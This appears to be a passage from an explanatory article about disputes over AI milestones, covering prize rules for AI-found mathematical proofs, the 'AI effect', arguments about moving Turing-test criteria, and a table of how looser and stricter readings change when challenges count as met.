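The Institute seems to be interpreting an old condition rather than adding a new one after the fact, though this is debatable. The 2018 rules require general acceptance but do not mention understanding, and one could argue that mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. But the rules also require expert refereeing and two years of rigorous examination, which would be odd if a computer check were sufficient. The rules give the Institute sole authority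 to interpret them.

MathWorld handles the disagreement by listing two statuses for each problem. It describes the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically "solved", while the Institute lists it as "active". The Poincaré conjecture also had conflicting statuses in the years before the Institute recognised Grigori Perelman's proof. Even if a journal published the Riemann proof tomorrow, the Institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

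The dispute over the Yang–Mills problem is simpler, because AI has solved only part of the problem. MathWorld reports that OpenAI announced a construction of the required theory in October, and that a group led by the physicist David Gross would examine it. In November the group found that the construction satisfied the Wightman axioms, a standard set of conditions for a quantum theory. This is much more than the two-dimensional version people had before. But the official problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a minimum mass, which nobody has supplied.

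### The AI effect

Many AI researchers complain of the *AI effect*, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar point in about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Tesler later called a misquotation. Tesler was describing people who stop using the word "intelligence" for anything a machine can do because they think intelligence makes humans special. Hofstadter's version also covers a harmless change of label, as when people stop calling route planning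 "AI" because it has become ordinary software.

Reactions to the Turing test show that the AI effect is real but far from universal. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, people who think the models have passed without being intelligent, and people who think the models have not passed. Only the second view fits the AI effect, and even then there may be good reasons for it. In an online discussion of Jones and Bergen's trials, one commenter conceded after reading Turing's original five-minute forecast that AI had met it, but still thought a stricter test would be useful.

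### The argument over changed criteria

Critics of bar-moving argue roughly as follows:

1. A sceptic says that machines lack some ability, and offers a task they can't do as evidence.
2. A machine does the task.
3. The sceptic still says that machines lack the ability, and names a harder task.
4. The sceptic would do this again after any success.
5. So no result could ever count against the claim, which makes it unfalsifiable.

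The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Someone who changes a test once may have learnt something about it, so critics need evidence of repeated changes or of a refusal to say what would be enough.

Defenders reply with an argument of their own:

1. The task was only ever a sign of a wider ability.
2. A good sign is one that systems without the ability rarely show.
3. A machine did the task but lacks the ability.
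4. So the task was a poor sign, and a better test is needed.

The third premise is the weak point here. The argument is circular if the only reason for saying that the machine lacks the ability is that it is a machine. Its defenders need separate evidence, such as Deep Blue's inability to do anything except play chess.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has the ability, and that it would pass the test half the time with the ability but only 5% of the time without it. A pass should then raise the sceptic's estimate from 10% to about 53%. If the sceptic decides afterwards that a system without the ability would also pass half the time, the estimate stays at 10%. That revision may be correct, but it cancels the effect of the result, so the sceptic needs a better reason for it than the result itself.

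The Turing test allows a comparison of the two arguments, because people published stricter versions both before and after GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute version in 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) opened in July 2022, more than two years before the pass. It requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. Somebody who relied on this test all along has not moved the bar, and the claim is falsifiable because a machine could pass. (The 2029 wager set out its own strict version even earlier, in 2002.)

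An early publication date is not a complete defence, however, because so many tests exist that a sceptic can nearly always find an old one that machines still fail. The defence works only if the sceptic was already relying on that test before machines passed the easier one.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed his test of unannounced computer work about nine months after GPT-4.5 passed the old test. The timing fits the critics' account, but the other facts fit it less well. Ng wanted a way to check companies' claims to have built AGI, and was not defending a claim that machines can't do something. Judges had also picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people, which was independent evidence against the old test. And Ng described a result that would count as success. The defenders have the better argument here, though they would lose it if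 a machine passed Ng's test and they replaced that one too.

Gary Marcus is harder to judge. He argued in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the 2025 result hardly mattered and that fooling ordinary people doesn't show that a machine could fool a trained judge. This looks like the AI effect, but Marcus had dismissed a similar claim in 2014 and published his own list of tasks in 2022. His wager with Miles Brundage commits him further, because both men agreed when they announced it that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If AI succeeds and Marcus then rejects the test, the critics will have a strong case.

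### How the reading changes the age

Different interpretations of a challenge can give dates of success that are decades apart. In this table, the year listed after each challenge is when it was declared, and ages are in whole years.

| Challenge | Looser reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Important new theorem (1958) | Any new theorem: met in 1996, after 38 years | A famous problem: met in 2026, after 68 years |
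| Turing's imitation game (1950) | Five minutes: met in 2025, after 74 years | Two hours with expert judges: unmet after 76 years |
| Accident-avoiding car (1988) | Finish a long course: met in 2005, after 16 years | Cut road deaths by 80%: unmet after 37 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (2019) | At any cost: met in 2024, after 5 years | Within contest limits: very probably met in 2026, after 7 years |
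| Winning NetHack (2020) | Any version: met in about 2015, before its declaration | A current version: met in 2026, after 6 years |

The choice of reading also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. On the looser readings, machines had met all five challenges before 2026, so none could add to that year's total. On the stricter readings, all five were open on 1 January and machines met three of them during the year, a hazard of 60%. This section covers these five because their wording is disputed, so 60% is not a typical rate. But for a sceptic who insists on the strict reading of every challenge, AI progress can appear to speed up suddenly in 2026.
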